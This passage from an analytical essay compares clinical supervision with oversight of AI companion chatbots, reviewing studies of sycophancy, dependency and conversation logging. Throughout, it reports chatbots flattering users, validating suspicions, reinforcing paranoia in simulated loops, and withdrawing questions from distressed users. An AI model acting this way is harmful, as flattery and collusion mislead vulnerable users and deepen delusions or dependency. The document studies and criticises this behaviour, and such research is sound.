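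Users sometimes notice sycophancy, though usually late. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, studied six months of Reddit discussions. One user asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague, and it confirmed every suspicion and praised the user's bravery. The user later concluded that they had read too much into the situation and that following the advice would have escalated an imaginary dispute. People who never notice sycophancy don't write such posts, so Reddit posts can't show how common they are.

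### What stands in for the helper's needs

The midwife benefits from staying silent because she avoids an awkward conversation. An AI system can be sycophantic without any such motive, so something else must explain why it keeps agreeing.

One explanation is that models are trained on approval. Developers commonly ask people to score a model's answers, then adjust the model towards answers like those that scored well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that the scorers like to hear that they are right, so validation can score well whether or not it helps anyone. Consistent with this, participants in Cheng's experiments rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the model more.

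This is a little like a therapist's wish to be liked, but it develops very differently. A therapist may grow fonder of a particular client and more afraid of losing him, so her collusion can deepen over the months. The AI's habit comes from training, so it is present from the first message, even with a new user.

The company's wish to keep its users is more like a real need, because somebody benefits. Cheng's participants were 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic model, so a company that makes its model less sycophantic might lose visits. This incentive doesn't establish that any company set out to build a sycophantic model. But a developer that profits from the avoidance and also reviews the conversations is in the position of a supervisor who would rather not discuss weight too, which suggests that the developer shouldn't be the only overseer.

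Only the user's own framing can build up within a single relationship. Dohnány and colleagues describe a loop in which a user states a belief, the chatbot validates it, and the user restates it with more confidence. That restatement enters the context window and shapes the chatbot's next reply. The researchers compare this loop to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

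Stored memory could carry the loop into later conversations. If the AI saved a note that the woman's sister is controlling, every new conversation would start from the woman's side of the quarrel.

To test the loop, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations of ten exchanges about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with a set level of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six styles, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Each side's paranoia drove the other's.

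This is a weak test, since the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia and no real person took part. It suggests that the loop can run once something has started it, but it doesn't show how often ordinary chatbots get into one. Two of the researchers report similar patterns among their own patients with emerging psychosis or mania. The researchers all acknowledge that much of the proposal is speculative.

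### Support that feeds the problem

Some of the same researchers later tested nine widely used chatbots with a method called SIM-VAIL, described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). They looked for replies that would be supportive in most settings but that sustain a particular user's vulnerability. For example, reassurance comforts most people, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may come back for more of it every hour and never learn to tolerate doubt.

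The researchers paired each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with each of six things a user might want, such as reassurance, closeness to the chatbot or permission for something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting users three times with each chatbot, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Automated judges scored the chatbots from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

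Scores for concerning behaviour rose as the conversations went on, and were highest with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and lowest with those who had OCD. Mentally healthy simulated users who wanted the same six things received significantly less concerning replies, so the harm depends on who receives the support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All nine models have since been superseded.

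The low scores for OCD are puzzling. Reassurance is a textbook example of kindness that sustains a problem, yet the replies to users who mainly wanted reassurance were among the least concerning in the study. Chatbots may handle these requests well, or kind replies may be hard to mark down, for an automated judge as well as for people.

Clinicians also found single exchanges hard to judge. When 27 of them rated exchanges for concerning behaviour, the correlation between two clinicians rating the same exchange was only 0.41. The automated judge's correlation with a clinician was 0.49, which Weilnhammer and colleagues treat as evidence for the judge. But the low correlation between clinicians also means that trained people who see one exchange often disagree about whether anything is wrong, as one would expect if the harm lies in the sequence of exchanges. A psychiatrist who read whole conversations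 agreed with the automated scores much more closely (0.73), though this psychiatrist was the study's first author.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in an unaltered copy. This gap is small on a ten-point scale, but it did not significantly shrink. The result only partly answers whether one bad reply makes the next more likely, a question the boundary studies left open, because the simulated user may also have reacted to the safer reply.

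The study's design may partly explain why risk rose over a conversation. The simulated user was trying to provoke a failure and could end the conversation after getting one, so many conversations would stop at their worst point. The chatbots also had no memory of earlier sessions, so the study leaves out the part of Dohnány's loop that matters most over months.

### Four weeks with GPT-4.1

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, studied real people over a longer period. They used transcripts from an earlier study in which 110 people talked with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. The system remembered previous sessions and had only minimal instructions, so that its default manner would show. The transcripts cover 386 conversations, with about 14,400 turns in total. They also analysed conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, but these did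 not follow the same people from week to week.

The researchers first had another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the turns into categories, and two researchers checked a sample of 300 exchanges. A user's message could express distress with an outside cause, such as a bereavement or a bad boss, express internal distress, such as hopelessness with no obvious trigger, ask for help, state a belief, or do none of these. The seven categories for replies included advice, follow-up questions, validation of feelings, and a single category for setting a boundary, pushing back or referring the user to outside help.

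Chu and colleagues next inferred GPT-4.1's response policy, the probability of each kind of reply given the user's current state. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a set of rewards that would explain it. The simplest way to estimate a policy is to count. If users expressed internal distress 100 times and the model asked a question in response 40 times, the estimate is 40%.

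The method assigns a reward to each pairing of a user state *s* and a reply *a*, and estimates from the transcripts which state tends to follow each pairing. It then calculates a value, Q(*s*, *a*), by adding the immediate reward to the slightly discounted value of the states likely to come next. The probability of a reply is proportional to e raised to the power Q. If Q is 1 higher for asking a question than for giving advice, the model is about 2.7 times as likely to ask. The method adjusts the rewards until the predicted mix of replies matches the real one.

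These rewards are a mathematical device and do not show what OpenAI trained the model to do. For GPT-4.1, the method predicted new conversations almost exactly as well as smoothed counting did, so its estimates are best read as smoothed percentages. Its main advantage is in rare situations, where counts are unreliable. The method uses only the user's latest state. A model that also used the chatbot's previous reply made better predictions, so the policy leaves out some of the effect that one reply has on the next.

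Chu and colleagues estimated a separate policy for each week and fitted a straight line through the four results, repeating this on 1,000 resampled versions of the data. For internal distress, the probability of a follow-up question fell by about 0.083 a week, or roughly 25 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. Other kinds of reply took up the difference:

| GPT-4.1's reply to internal distress | Change per week, in percentage points |
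| --- | --- |
| Follow-up question | −8.3 |
| Boundary, pushback or referral | +3.7 |
| Expression of care | +2.0 |
| Advice | +1.4 |
| Other | +0.6 |
| Validation of feelings | +0.4 |
| Agreement with a belief | +0.2 |

Only the first two changes are statistically significant. If the model had been growing more sycophantic, validation and agreement should have risen, but they hardly changed, so the audit found little sign that the model became more flattering over the four weeks.

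Chu and colleagues then broke down the combined category across all messages, not only those about internal distress. Its share of replies rose from about 1% in the first week to 2.5% in the fourth. Boundary-setting made up 55% of the increase and referral 37%. Only 8% was substantive pushback, meaning replies that challenged what the user thought or planned. Questions and pushback are both corrective friction because they make a person examine a belief or plan, but the questions became rarer and pushback rose too little to replace them.

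### Collusion, withdrawal or caution

Chu and colleagues interpret the change as gradual disengagement, but it can be read more charitably. GPT-4.1 is not a therapist, and someone who says for the fourth week running that everything feels hopeless should probably hear about outside help. A referral also acknowledges the problem openly, which the midwife never did.

But a careful helper who is worried enough to refer someone would normally ask more questions, such as how long this has been going on and whether anyone else knows. Chu and colleagues also cite research in which referral-heavy replies reduced people's motivation to seek help. If the model suggests a counsellor and then stops asking questions, the user may conclude that the subject is closed.

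A helper can also collude by withdrawing. *Clinician Diagnostic Ratings and Countertransference Reactions Towards Grandiose and Vulnerable Narcissism* (2025) repeats advice that therapists should not "withdraw and collude with the patient's denial of pathology". The oncologist's harsh refusal worked in much the same way. But we could call GPT-4.1's behaviour collusion only if we knew that its users were also glad to drop the subject. The categories record what kind of reply the model gave, but not which subject the model and the user stopped discussing.

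The system may also have asked fewer questions by the fourth week because it remembered what users had already told it, just as a therapist asks fewer questions about a client's family once she knows who everyone is. The study had no version without memory for comparison. The users may have changed as well. The mix of distress, requests and other messages stayed about the same from week to week, and questions still fell when Chu and colleagues held that mix fixed. But they concede that people may have disclosed more serious things within each category, which would justify more referrals.

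Of the three labels, withdrawal best fits the figures for internal distress, but those figures are less reliable than they look. When Chu and colleagues checked the result with simple counts, the fall in questions about internal distress was smaller (about 5.6 points a week) and no longer statistically significant. The fall for distress with an outside cause held up well in the same check, but boundaries, pushback and referrals hardly increased there. Most of the difference went to advice, although that rise was not significant. The best-supported finding is therefore that the model asked distressed people fewer questions. The evidence that it also handed them off comes from the smaller and noisier part of the data.

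The finding about pushback is weaker still. Gemini identified only about a third of the replies that the human checkers placed in the combined category, and it often labelled corrective replies as validation. GPT-4.1 may therefore have gently challenged people more often than the audit shows. The first week contained only 21 replies in the category, and pushback's share of the increase was 23% instead of 8% when Chu and colleagues compared the early weeks with the later ones. The increase itself is probably real, since a different AI model independently labelled the conversations and found a rise from 2.9% to 6.0%.

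Four weekly conversations are also very light use for a companion system, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model. A newer model might ask more or fewer questions as its conversations with someone continue.

Participants with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness were asked about distress with an outside cause less often than the others, by 27 percentage points. This result is exploratory and deserves a follow-up with more people. If it holds up, the model is asking too few questions of the people who should get the most.

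Reading one person's conversations in order might show whether a particular referral was caution or avoidance, which percentages will not show. For example, if the model suggested a counsellor in week three, a reviewer could check whether it asked in week four how that had gone.

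## Dependency and harmful reliance

A reviewer who checks whether GPT-4.1 asked about the counsellor will also want to know whether the user went. A user who prefers to keep talking to the model may be getting useful support from it, or may be replacing everyone else with it. Therapists also have to distinguish helpful reliance from harmful reliance, because many clients come to depend on their therapist and that dependence can be useful in treatment.

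### Dependence that treatment can use

Two hypothetical patients have avoided buses for a year because of panic attacks. Both see a therapist every Thursday and say they could not cope without therapy. In his second month, the first man rides two stops, largely because he can tell his therapist about it on Thursday. By the fifth month he takes the bus to work without thinking of her, and he has told his brother about the panic. After five months the second man still walks everywhere, asks his therapist before accepting invitations, and has stopped confiding in his brother because she understands him better.

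Attachment theory, first developed to explain the tie between infants and caregivers, has terms for the difference. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) explains that a close person can be a "safe haven", someone to turn to when upset, and also a "secure base", someone whose support makes it easier to go out and deal with everything else. Both men have a safe haven, but what the man on the bus does outside the sessions shows that only he also has a secure base. How strongly a client feels the need for the therapist is weaker evidence, since the two men would describe that need in the same words.

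Supervisors ask about the client's life between appointments. Frequent calls and messages to the therapist are one warning sign of dependency, though some treatments plan for them. Dialectical behaviour therapy, which therapists often use with people who harm themselves, includes short phone calls to coach the client through a crisis. A supervisor would ask whether the therapist and client agreed on the contact, whether the client tries anything else before calling, and whether the calls are becoming more frequent.

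Shrinking outside support is harder to notice because the client describes what happened that week and is unlikely to mention that he didn't call his brother. A supervisor can ask who else knows about the problem, and whether the client has stopped mentioning people he used to talk about. Inability to end therapy shows when a new crisis follows every mention of finishing. The therapist may be the one who can't stop, because she is fond of the client or needs the fee, so a supervisor also has to ask about her reasons for continuing.

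Goals help keep dependence useful. "Take the bus to work" is a better goal than "feel more confident", because the therapist and client can both tell whether it has happened. Every few sessions they can review the goals and decide whether to carry on, change course or stop. In time-limited therapy they also know from the start roughly when the last session will be, and they spend some of the final meetings on how the client will manage alone. Open-ended therapy has no such date, and some people benefit from years of support. But at each review, both people still have to give a reason for continuing.

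A companion system has no appointments, so there is no period between sessions in which contact could become excessive. Its only information about the user's brother is what the user types. The user can leave at any time, but there is no set date when they have to consider leaving.

### Fourteen behaviours in donated transcripts

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of dependency in real conversations with companion systems. They define emotional overreliance as turning to an AI for emotional support in a way that becomes compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, and they don't treat seeking such support as a problem in itself. They define relational harm separately, as an adverse outcome that arises within or through the relationship, so they can check how often it occurs alongside overreliance.

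Users of Character.AI and Replika had donated their chat histories to an earlier study. Nguyen and colleagues removed transcripts that were purely role-play, since a person voicing a fictional character may not be expressing their own feelings. This left 114 transcripts from 110 adults. The team drew on previous research to list 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. Three to five annotators read each transcript, and the team kept the labels that most of the annotators agreed on.

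At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but only 9.8% of the users' turns contained one.

| Behaviour | Instances | Transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing one's private life | 608 | 35 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 178 | 16 |
| Letting it judge emotional matters | 87 | 13 |
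| Distress over how it plays its role | 42 | 8 |
| Taking on emotions from it | 32 | 9 |
| Distress about the attachment | 27 | 2 |
| Making it part of one's identity | 26 | 3 |
| Distress after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 |
| Claiming that it is uniquely important | 16 | 5 |
| Feeling less alone | 7 | 4 |
| Having no need to talk to others | 5 | 5 |
| Compulsive return | 1 | 1 |

The figure of 63.2% is better evidence that emotional involvement is common among these users than that overreliance is. Sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a companion make up 62% of all instances, and Nguyen and colleagues stress that neither is harmful in itself. The behaviours closest to "compulsive" and "exclusive" are compulsive return, having no need to talk to others, and claims that the AI is uniquely important. Together they account for 22 of 1,711 instances, or 1.3%. Letting the AI judge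 emotional matters, such as whether one is overthinking a relationship, comes closest to a loss of autonomy and accounts for another 87 instances.

The behaviours were also concentrated in a few transcripts. Five transcripts held 60.7% of the coded turns, and two of those held 43%. Among the 72 transcripts with any such behaviour, the median had four coded turns. An average across users therefore represents few of them, and someone who wanted to read the most worrying conversations in full might have only a few to get through.

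Harms appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%), and 13 of the 35 kinds of harm did not appear. The others varied a lot in seriousness. When one man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, it asked for his name, and he felt that it wasn't listening. A woman who had been taking a character's advice about her boyfriend said she would hold it responsible if they broke up and things went badly. Another woman's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, which most professionals would probably approve of. She replied that she could not afford one and that she was starting to hate herself.

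Overreliance and harm often occurred together, in part because much the same thing was sometimes labelled as both. The list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", which overlap with the overreliant behaviours. Depending on the AI for comfort coincided with a harm 25 times, and in 11 of these the harm was dependency. Nguyen and colleagues treat the behaviours only as possible risk indicators, and say their data cannot establish that any of them causes harm.

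The transcripts are also a poor guide to what happens over months. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable timestamps, the median history spanned 0.1 days, or a little over two hours, and contained two sessions. The mean was 92 days because some histories were very long. At least half of these histories were too short to show a habit forming, so it is not very reassuring that compulsive return turned up only once.

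Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three open-weight models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) could detect the behaviours automatically. They scored each attempt by F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that really contained the behaviour with the share of real cases found. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and prompt met both their F1 standard of 0.70 and a second threshold for balanced performance. The researchers had rebalanced the test sets so that one message in five contained the behaviour. Most of these behaviours are much rarer in ordinary conversations, so a larger share of the flagged messages would be false positives there.

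None of the models found any cases of compulsive return or of having no need to talk to others, the two closest matches to what a supervisor asks about ending and outside support. There was only one example of compulsive return and five of having no need to talk to others, so the failure is little evidence of what the models could do with more data. Text may also be the wrong place to look for compulsive return. The annotators agreed about it less than about any other behaviour or harm for which Nguyen and colleagues could calculate agreement, and a log of when someone opens the app would probably show it better.

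### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later, by which time 108 had stopped using chatbots. They asked how much the chatbot was part of daily life, how much people used it for companionship, and how much they disclosed to it. People who used the chatbot intensively at the start were more likely to be using it a year later, and by then they also disclosed more and used it more for companionship.

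The researchers found no significant direct association between engagement at the start and well-being a year later, but they did find indirect ones, which they calculated by multiplying the associations along a chain. Chatbot use that was one standard deviation more intensive at follow-up was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people in person. One standard deviation more time with people was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. The product is about −0.02. On a scale with the same spread as IQ, where a standard deviation is 15 points, this would be roughly a third of a point. A second chain, from early engagement through continued engagement to lower well-being, gave figures of −0.02 to −0.03.

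According to the subtitle, sustained companionship predicts lower well-being "through lower human interaction". This wording suggests cause and effect, but Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the follow-up survey, at the same time as they measured chatbot use and well-being. Suppose a user's best friend moves to another city in March. By September the user sees fewer people, feels worse and talks to Character.AI more. The results would show the same pattern even if the app had done no harm. The reverse could happen to someone who falls in love and no longer has time for a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being at the start of the year, but this does not account for events during the year.

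The researchers also lost 63% of the original group, largely because many people had left the site used to recruit them. Those who returned had used the chatbot less intensively at the start and had lower well-being than those who dropped out. A statistical correction can allow for differences like these, but not for unmeasured ones. Still, a tiny association across 439 people does not rule out a large effect on a few of them, and Nguyen's transcripts suggest that heavy involvement is concentrated in a few people.

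If frequent contact is an ambiguous sign in therapy, hours of AI use may be too. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 adults a year after they had taken part in a five-week experiment. In the group that had used an AI for at least ten minutes a day to talk about personal struggles and stress, attachment rose during the experiment but self-reported dependence did not. The later survey measured problematic use, meaning use that is hard to regulate and interferes with the rest of life. People with stronger motives of any kind for using AI, including practical ones, had higher scores. Emotional use accounted for much more of this link than frequency of use did.

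This is a reason to ask what people use the system for before counting their hours, though a weaker one than it looks. The scale for problematic use includes turning to the AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is itself an emotional use. Scores for emotional and problematic use would therefore correlate to some extent even if emotional use had no connection to addiction.

### Trials that assigned the chatbot

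Random assignment should put about as many people whose friend moved away in each group, so that such losses don't bias the comparison. This works only for comparisons between the conditions that researchers assign. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

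The current version of the paper reports no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. The first version, from March 2025, reported better outcomes with voice than with text after adjusting for time spent. But people assigned to voice talked for longer, so the comparison is no longer randomised once it adjusts for time.

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. Although this finding comes from a trial, it is correlational, like Zhang's, because nobody was assigned the extra minutes. Lonely people may have talked longer. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether four weeks of use is better or worse than none.

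In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the system's manner instead. They adjusted the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B, much as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and keen on a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Those with the warmer versions felt about six points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. Warmth made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

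Kirk and colleagues also tracked how much each person liked the AI and how sad they were to stop using it, a measure of wanting. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern familiar from addiction. Random variation would put some people in this group anyway, so comparing versions of the AI is more informative. The researchers estimate one extra case for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one. The versions that produced the most attachment were only moderately warm, and the typical model released in 2025 was near that level.

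In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between the groups, but with so few people, the trial could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

Other studies found benefits. In a seven-day study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell more among people who sent more messages to a companion, although this result was only just significant. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), an overview, describes a six-week study of college students in which a companion designed for wellness improved emotional and general well-being. It also describes a comparison in which texting a randomly assigned student every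 day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI did, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A conversation can leave someone feeling better that evening without changing how lonely they are a month later. In Kirk's trial, the warmer versions lifted participants' mood, but the effect faded over the four weeks. A wellness app also differs from a general chatbot with a friendly manner. The trials so far give no good reason to think that a few minutes of use a day makes most adults lonelier, and little reason to expect a lasting benefit.

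They provide much less evidence about heavy use. Fang's participants averaged about five minutes a day. The 467 people in Sahandi and Banks's survey, all of whom used AI socially, averaged about five and a half hours a week, roughly nine times as much. On average, they had had their companion for a year and a half. Ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers assign people to several hours of use a day for a year, so evidence about such use will probably have to come from surveys and logs.

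### When attachment is worth having

One view holds that relying on an AI, like relying on a spouse, a dog or a diary, should not be presumed a disorder, and that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to interfere. Suh and colleagues cite critics who argue that even intensive use of ChatGPT should not count as pathological without clear evidence of lost control, distress and impaired functioning. Nguyen and colleagues add that any list of warning signs contains assumptions about how people ought to seek comfort. Those assumptions matter most for people whose circumstances leave them few other sources of comfort. An automatic check harms such people when it wrongly interrupts a relationship that helps them.

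There is some evidence that users benefit from these relationships. Sahandi and Banks sorted their 467 users into five groups, from people who treated the AI as a tool to people with an intimate bond. The closer the bond, the more the AI gave them a sense of care and belonging. Users could feel deep companionship without believing that the AI had a mind, which counts against the idea that close users must be confused about what they are talking to. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed Reddit posts that appeared to be by or about teenagers. The posters described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult relationships, as well as dependence and trouble at school.

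However, closeness was only weakly related to loneliness in Sahandi and Banks's survey. A user can feel cared for by the AI and be about as lonely as before. The survey also sampled people who were using a companion at the time, so it would have missed anyone who had quit because it didn't help. The man who stopped confiding in his brother would still have said in any survey that his therapist made him feel understood.

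It seems right to treat attachment itself as neutral, since both Nguyen's definition and the critics' argument locate the problem in lost control and in what the relationship displaces. A supervisor would look for these problems and would not try to talk a client out of being fond of the therapist. In practice, a conversation log shows plenty of fondness but hardly any sign of what the relationship displaces, so someone has to ask about it.

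### In place of a last session

An AI relationship usually has no planned end, and imposing one on everybody would be strange. But a planned ending in therapy also makes the therapist and client ask what the relationship is for and how the client would do without it. Scheduled check-ins could prompt the same questions. When someone starts using a companion for support, the product could ask what they hope will be different in three months. Three months later, it would show them their answer and ask whether that has happened, whom else they have talked to about it, and whether they have tried and failed to use the companion less.

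Such a review should probably happen outside the chat. A companion character that asks whether the user has become too dependent on it invites reassurance, and the company has a financial interest in the reply. A short form that the character doesn't see or comment on would be better, and a person could go through it with users whose answers are worrying.

A planned break from AI would test the answers. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than 30 assistants in the participants' browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. People in that group also saw others in person more often, and some asked friends or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked the AI. Their mood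 and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the break ended, they were still less lonely than the one-day group, though they also reported using AI less by then.

The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in, so some may have reported the change they expected. They had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which a person who felt unable to stop might well refuse. 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and a break from a companion could have a different effect. It could free up more time for other people or take away someone's only support. Still, unlike Zhang's survey, the trial gives causal evidence that ordinary use can displace some human contact.

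The break affected loneliness more in people who had held their accounts for longer, but its effect did not vary with hours of daily use. If this holds for companion systems, a review every few months makes more sense than one that starts only when use passes a limit.

Missing the AI during a break would be weak evidence of dependency. In Kirk's trial, sadness about conversations ending rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and clients are often sad at the end of therapy that went well. What people do during the break is better evidence. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) found 153 posts about relapse, recovery and support on two Reddit forums devoted to AI's dangers and chatbot addiction. We can't tell from such forums how common the problem is, but repeated failure to stay away is closer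 than sadness to what therapists mean by an inability to end.

How the AI handles a goodbye also matters. Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to the AI at the end, and 44% did. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. A break should therefore be voluntary, have a date the user knows in advance, and not begin with the character suddenly turning formal. These conditions also distinguish a break from a service closing without warning, which has left some users grieving.

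If a woman told her AI companion every evening about a quarrel with her sister, a reviewer would ask at three months when the sisters last spoke. If they hadn't spoken since the quarrel, a week's break from the companion would give her some free evenings to phone her sister.

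## What a supervisor can see

A reviewer can ask about the sister only if she knows about the quarrel. In therapy, a supervisor mostly learns such things from the supervisee, who chooses what to mention. The supervisor can also read the supervisee's notes, listen to recordings or watch sessions live. The operator of an AI system can keep every conversation in full, so a reviewer doesn't have to rely on what the helper admits, but somebody then holds all those conversations.

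### Accounts, notes, recordings and live sessions

A supervisee's own account is quick: the counsellor whose sessions with a divorced man had become too pleasant could cover five months in ten minutes. She could also mention things a recording would miss, such as feeling relieved when he cancelled. But she could report only what she had noticed. Hess, Knox and colleagues (2008), in *Predoctoral Interns' Nondisclosure in Supervision*, distinguish deliberate withholding from unintentional nondisclosure, where supervisees fail to convey something complicated or aren't sure what is appropriate to share.

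Her written notes help with dates. They might record that the man last mentioned his brother in March, which she has since forgotten. But she wrote them knowing that her supervisor might read them, so they have most of the same gaps as her spoken account.

A recording gives the supervisor evidence that the counsellor didn't write. The supervisor can hear the client hesitate before he says he is fine, and hear the counsellor change the subject. Tone of voice carries information that a transcript loses. *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites research on software that looked for depression in recorded interviews. Its F1 score was about 0.67 with the transcript alone and 0.77 with the transcript and audio together.

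The drawback of recordings is that an hour's session takes an hour to hear. If the supervisee picks which ten minutes to play, the supervisor is again relying on the supervisee's judgement. Apostol, Turner and colleagues point out in *Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision* (2025) that recordings are not always feasible or routine, so supervisors still depend mainly on what supervisees tell them.

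Live observation lets the supervisor step in during the session. Suppose in a "bug-in-the-eye" session the client mentions that he spent his birthday alone, and the therapist asks about his job instead. The supervisor, watching from elsewhere, types "Ask about the birthday". The therapist reads this on her screen while the client is still talking and returns to the subject a minute later. Schreyer and colleagues also describe a version with spoken comments, and cite reviews in which live supervision worked about as well as other kinds.

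The client benefits from the correction immediately instead of a week later. But the therapist has to read and listen at the same time, and she and the client may both behave differently when they know someone is watching. The supervisor also sees only that day's session, so they won't notice if the therapist has been letting sessions run over by a few more minutes each month.

### What supervisees keep back

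The best-known study of non-disclosure is a 1996 survey of trainee psychologists by Ladany and colleagues. Later papers report its main result differently. Apostol and colleagues write that 97.2% of the trainees withheld negative feelings about their supervisor, while Cook, Welfare and Romero write that 97.2% withheld information of any kind. Žvelc and Žvelc (2021), in *Supervisees’ experience of non-disclosure in psychotherapy supervision*, report that 90% withheld negative thoughts and feelings about the supervisor. The last two figures are compatible, so 97.2% is probably the share who withheld anything at all.

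About 44% of Ladany's trainees withheld a clinical mistake, such as forgetting to follow up a referral or leaving a risk assessment incomplete. Trainees reported withholding something an average of about eight times over 15 sessions.

In 2010, Mehr and colleagues asked trainees about only their most recent supervision session, and 84.3% said they had withheld something from their supervisor. In most cases, neither the trainee nor the supervisor had raised the subject.

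Other studies found less withholding. Cook and colleagues asked 110 trainee counsellors to describe a time when they had decided not to share something significant with their current supervisor, and 60% described one. Žvelc and Žvelc gave 50 supervisees in Slovenia, some of them experienced therapists, a questionnaire straight after supervision. They had kept something to themselves in 21% of sessions. Žvelc and Žvelc also cite a 2002 study in which participants recalled a clinical mistake, and 90% said they had told their supervisor about it.

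These figures differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Mehr and colleagues gave people six categories of non-disclosure with examples, which would jog their memories. Žvelc and Žvelc asked only whether supervisees had preferred to keep anything to themselves. Cook and colleagues took answers such as "N/A" to mean that the trainee had never withheld anything, although a trainee with something to hide might well write that.

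The highest figures also include things a supervisor may not need to know, since Ladany's categories cover personal matters and reactions to the supervisor's appearance. Mistakes with clients matter much more. In Cook's sample, 15 of the 110 trainees (14%) described hiding one, but the researchers coded only one type of withholding per person, so others may have hidden mistakes too. Even the lower figures are high enough that a supervisor who hears about no mistakes shouldn't conclude there were none.

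Apostol and colleagues looked for the causes by combining eight qualitative studies of 180 supervisees, 110 of whom came from a single study. Shame is one cause, because admitting a mistake can feel like admitting to being a bad therapist. Evaluation makes this worse, since the supervisor who should hear about the mistake may also decide whether the trainee qualifies. Supervisees therefore test how a supervisor might react before they say anything risky. Supervisors who seem all-knowing, are inflexible, or never share their own difficulties tend to hear less.

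A supervisor has more power over a supervisee when she is also their manager, which supports BACP's rule keeping the two roles apart. American training gives the supervisor more power to protect clients, but she probably hears less from supervisees as a result.

Trainees withhold important things even from supervisors with whom they have a good relationship. Hess and colleagues interviewed 14 trainees near the end of their doctoral training about something important they had withheld. The eight with good supervisory relationships had mostly withheld personal reactions to clients, which a supervisor would need to know about to spot collusion or boundary erosion. The six with problematic relationships had mostly withheld their dissatisfaction with supervision itself. The study doesn't measure how often people in good relationships withhold things, because everyone in it had agreed to describe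 a time they had withheld something. Trainees in the good relationships thought it would have helped them speak if the supervisor had asked more questions or described a similar difficulty of her own, while those in the problematic relationships thought nothing would have helped.

### Complete logs and their gaps

If the operator of an AI system keeps full logs, a reviewer can find the evening when a companion first told the user that her sister was controlling, and read what the user had said just before. The reviewer doesn't depend on anyone remembering the exchange or being brave enough to mention it.

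Besides the messages, a reviewer needs the operator's instructions and the stored notes about the user that the model worked from for each reply. She also needs to know which version of the model produced the reply, because the operator may have updated the model halfway through. Otherwise, she can't tell whether the companion became more affectionate because of an update, a saved note or the user's own messages.

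Even a complete log covers only one product. The user may have made up with her sister without mentioning it to the companion. She may also be asking ChatGPT for a second opinion on everything the companion says, or using three other companions. If a reviewer sees an hour of use a day, that could be a quarter of her total AI use or nearly all of it.

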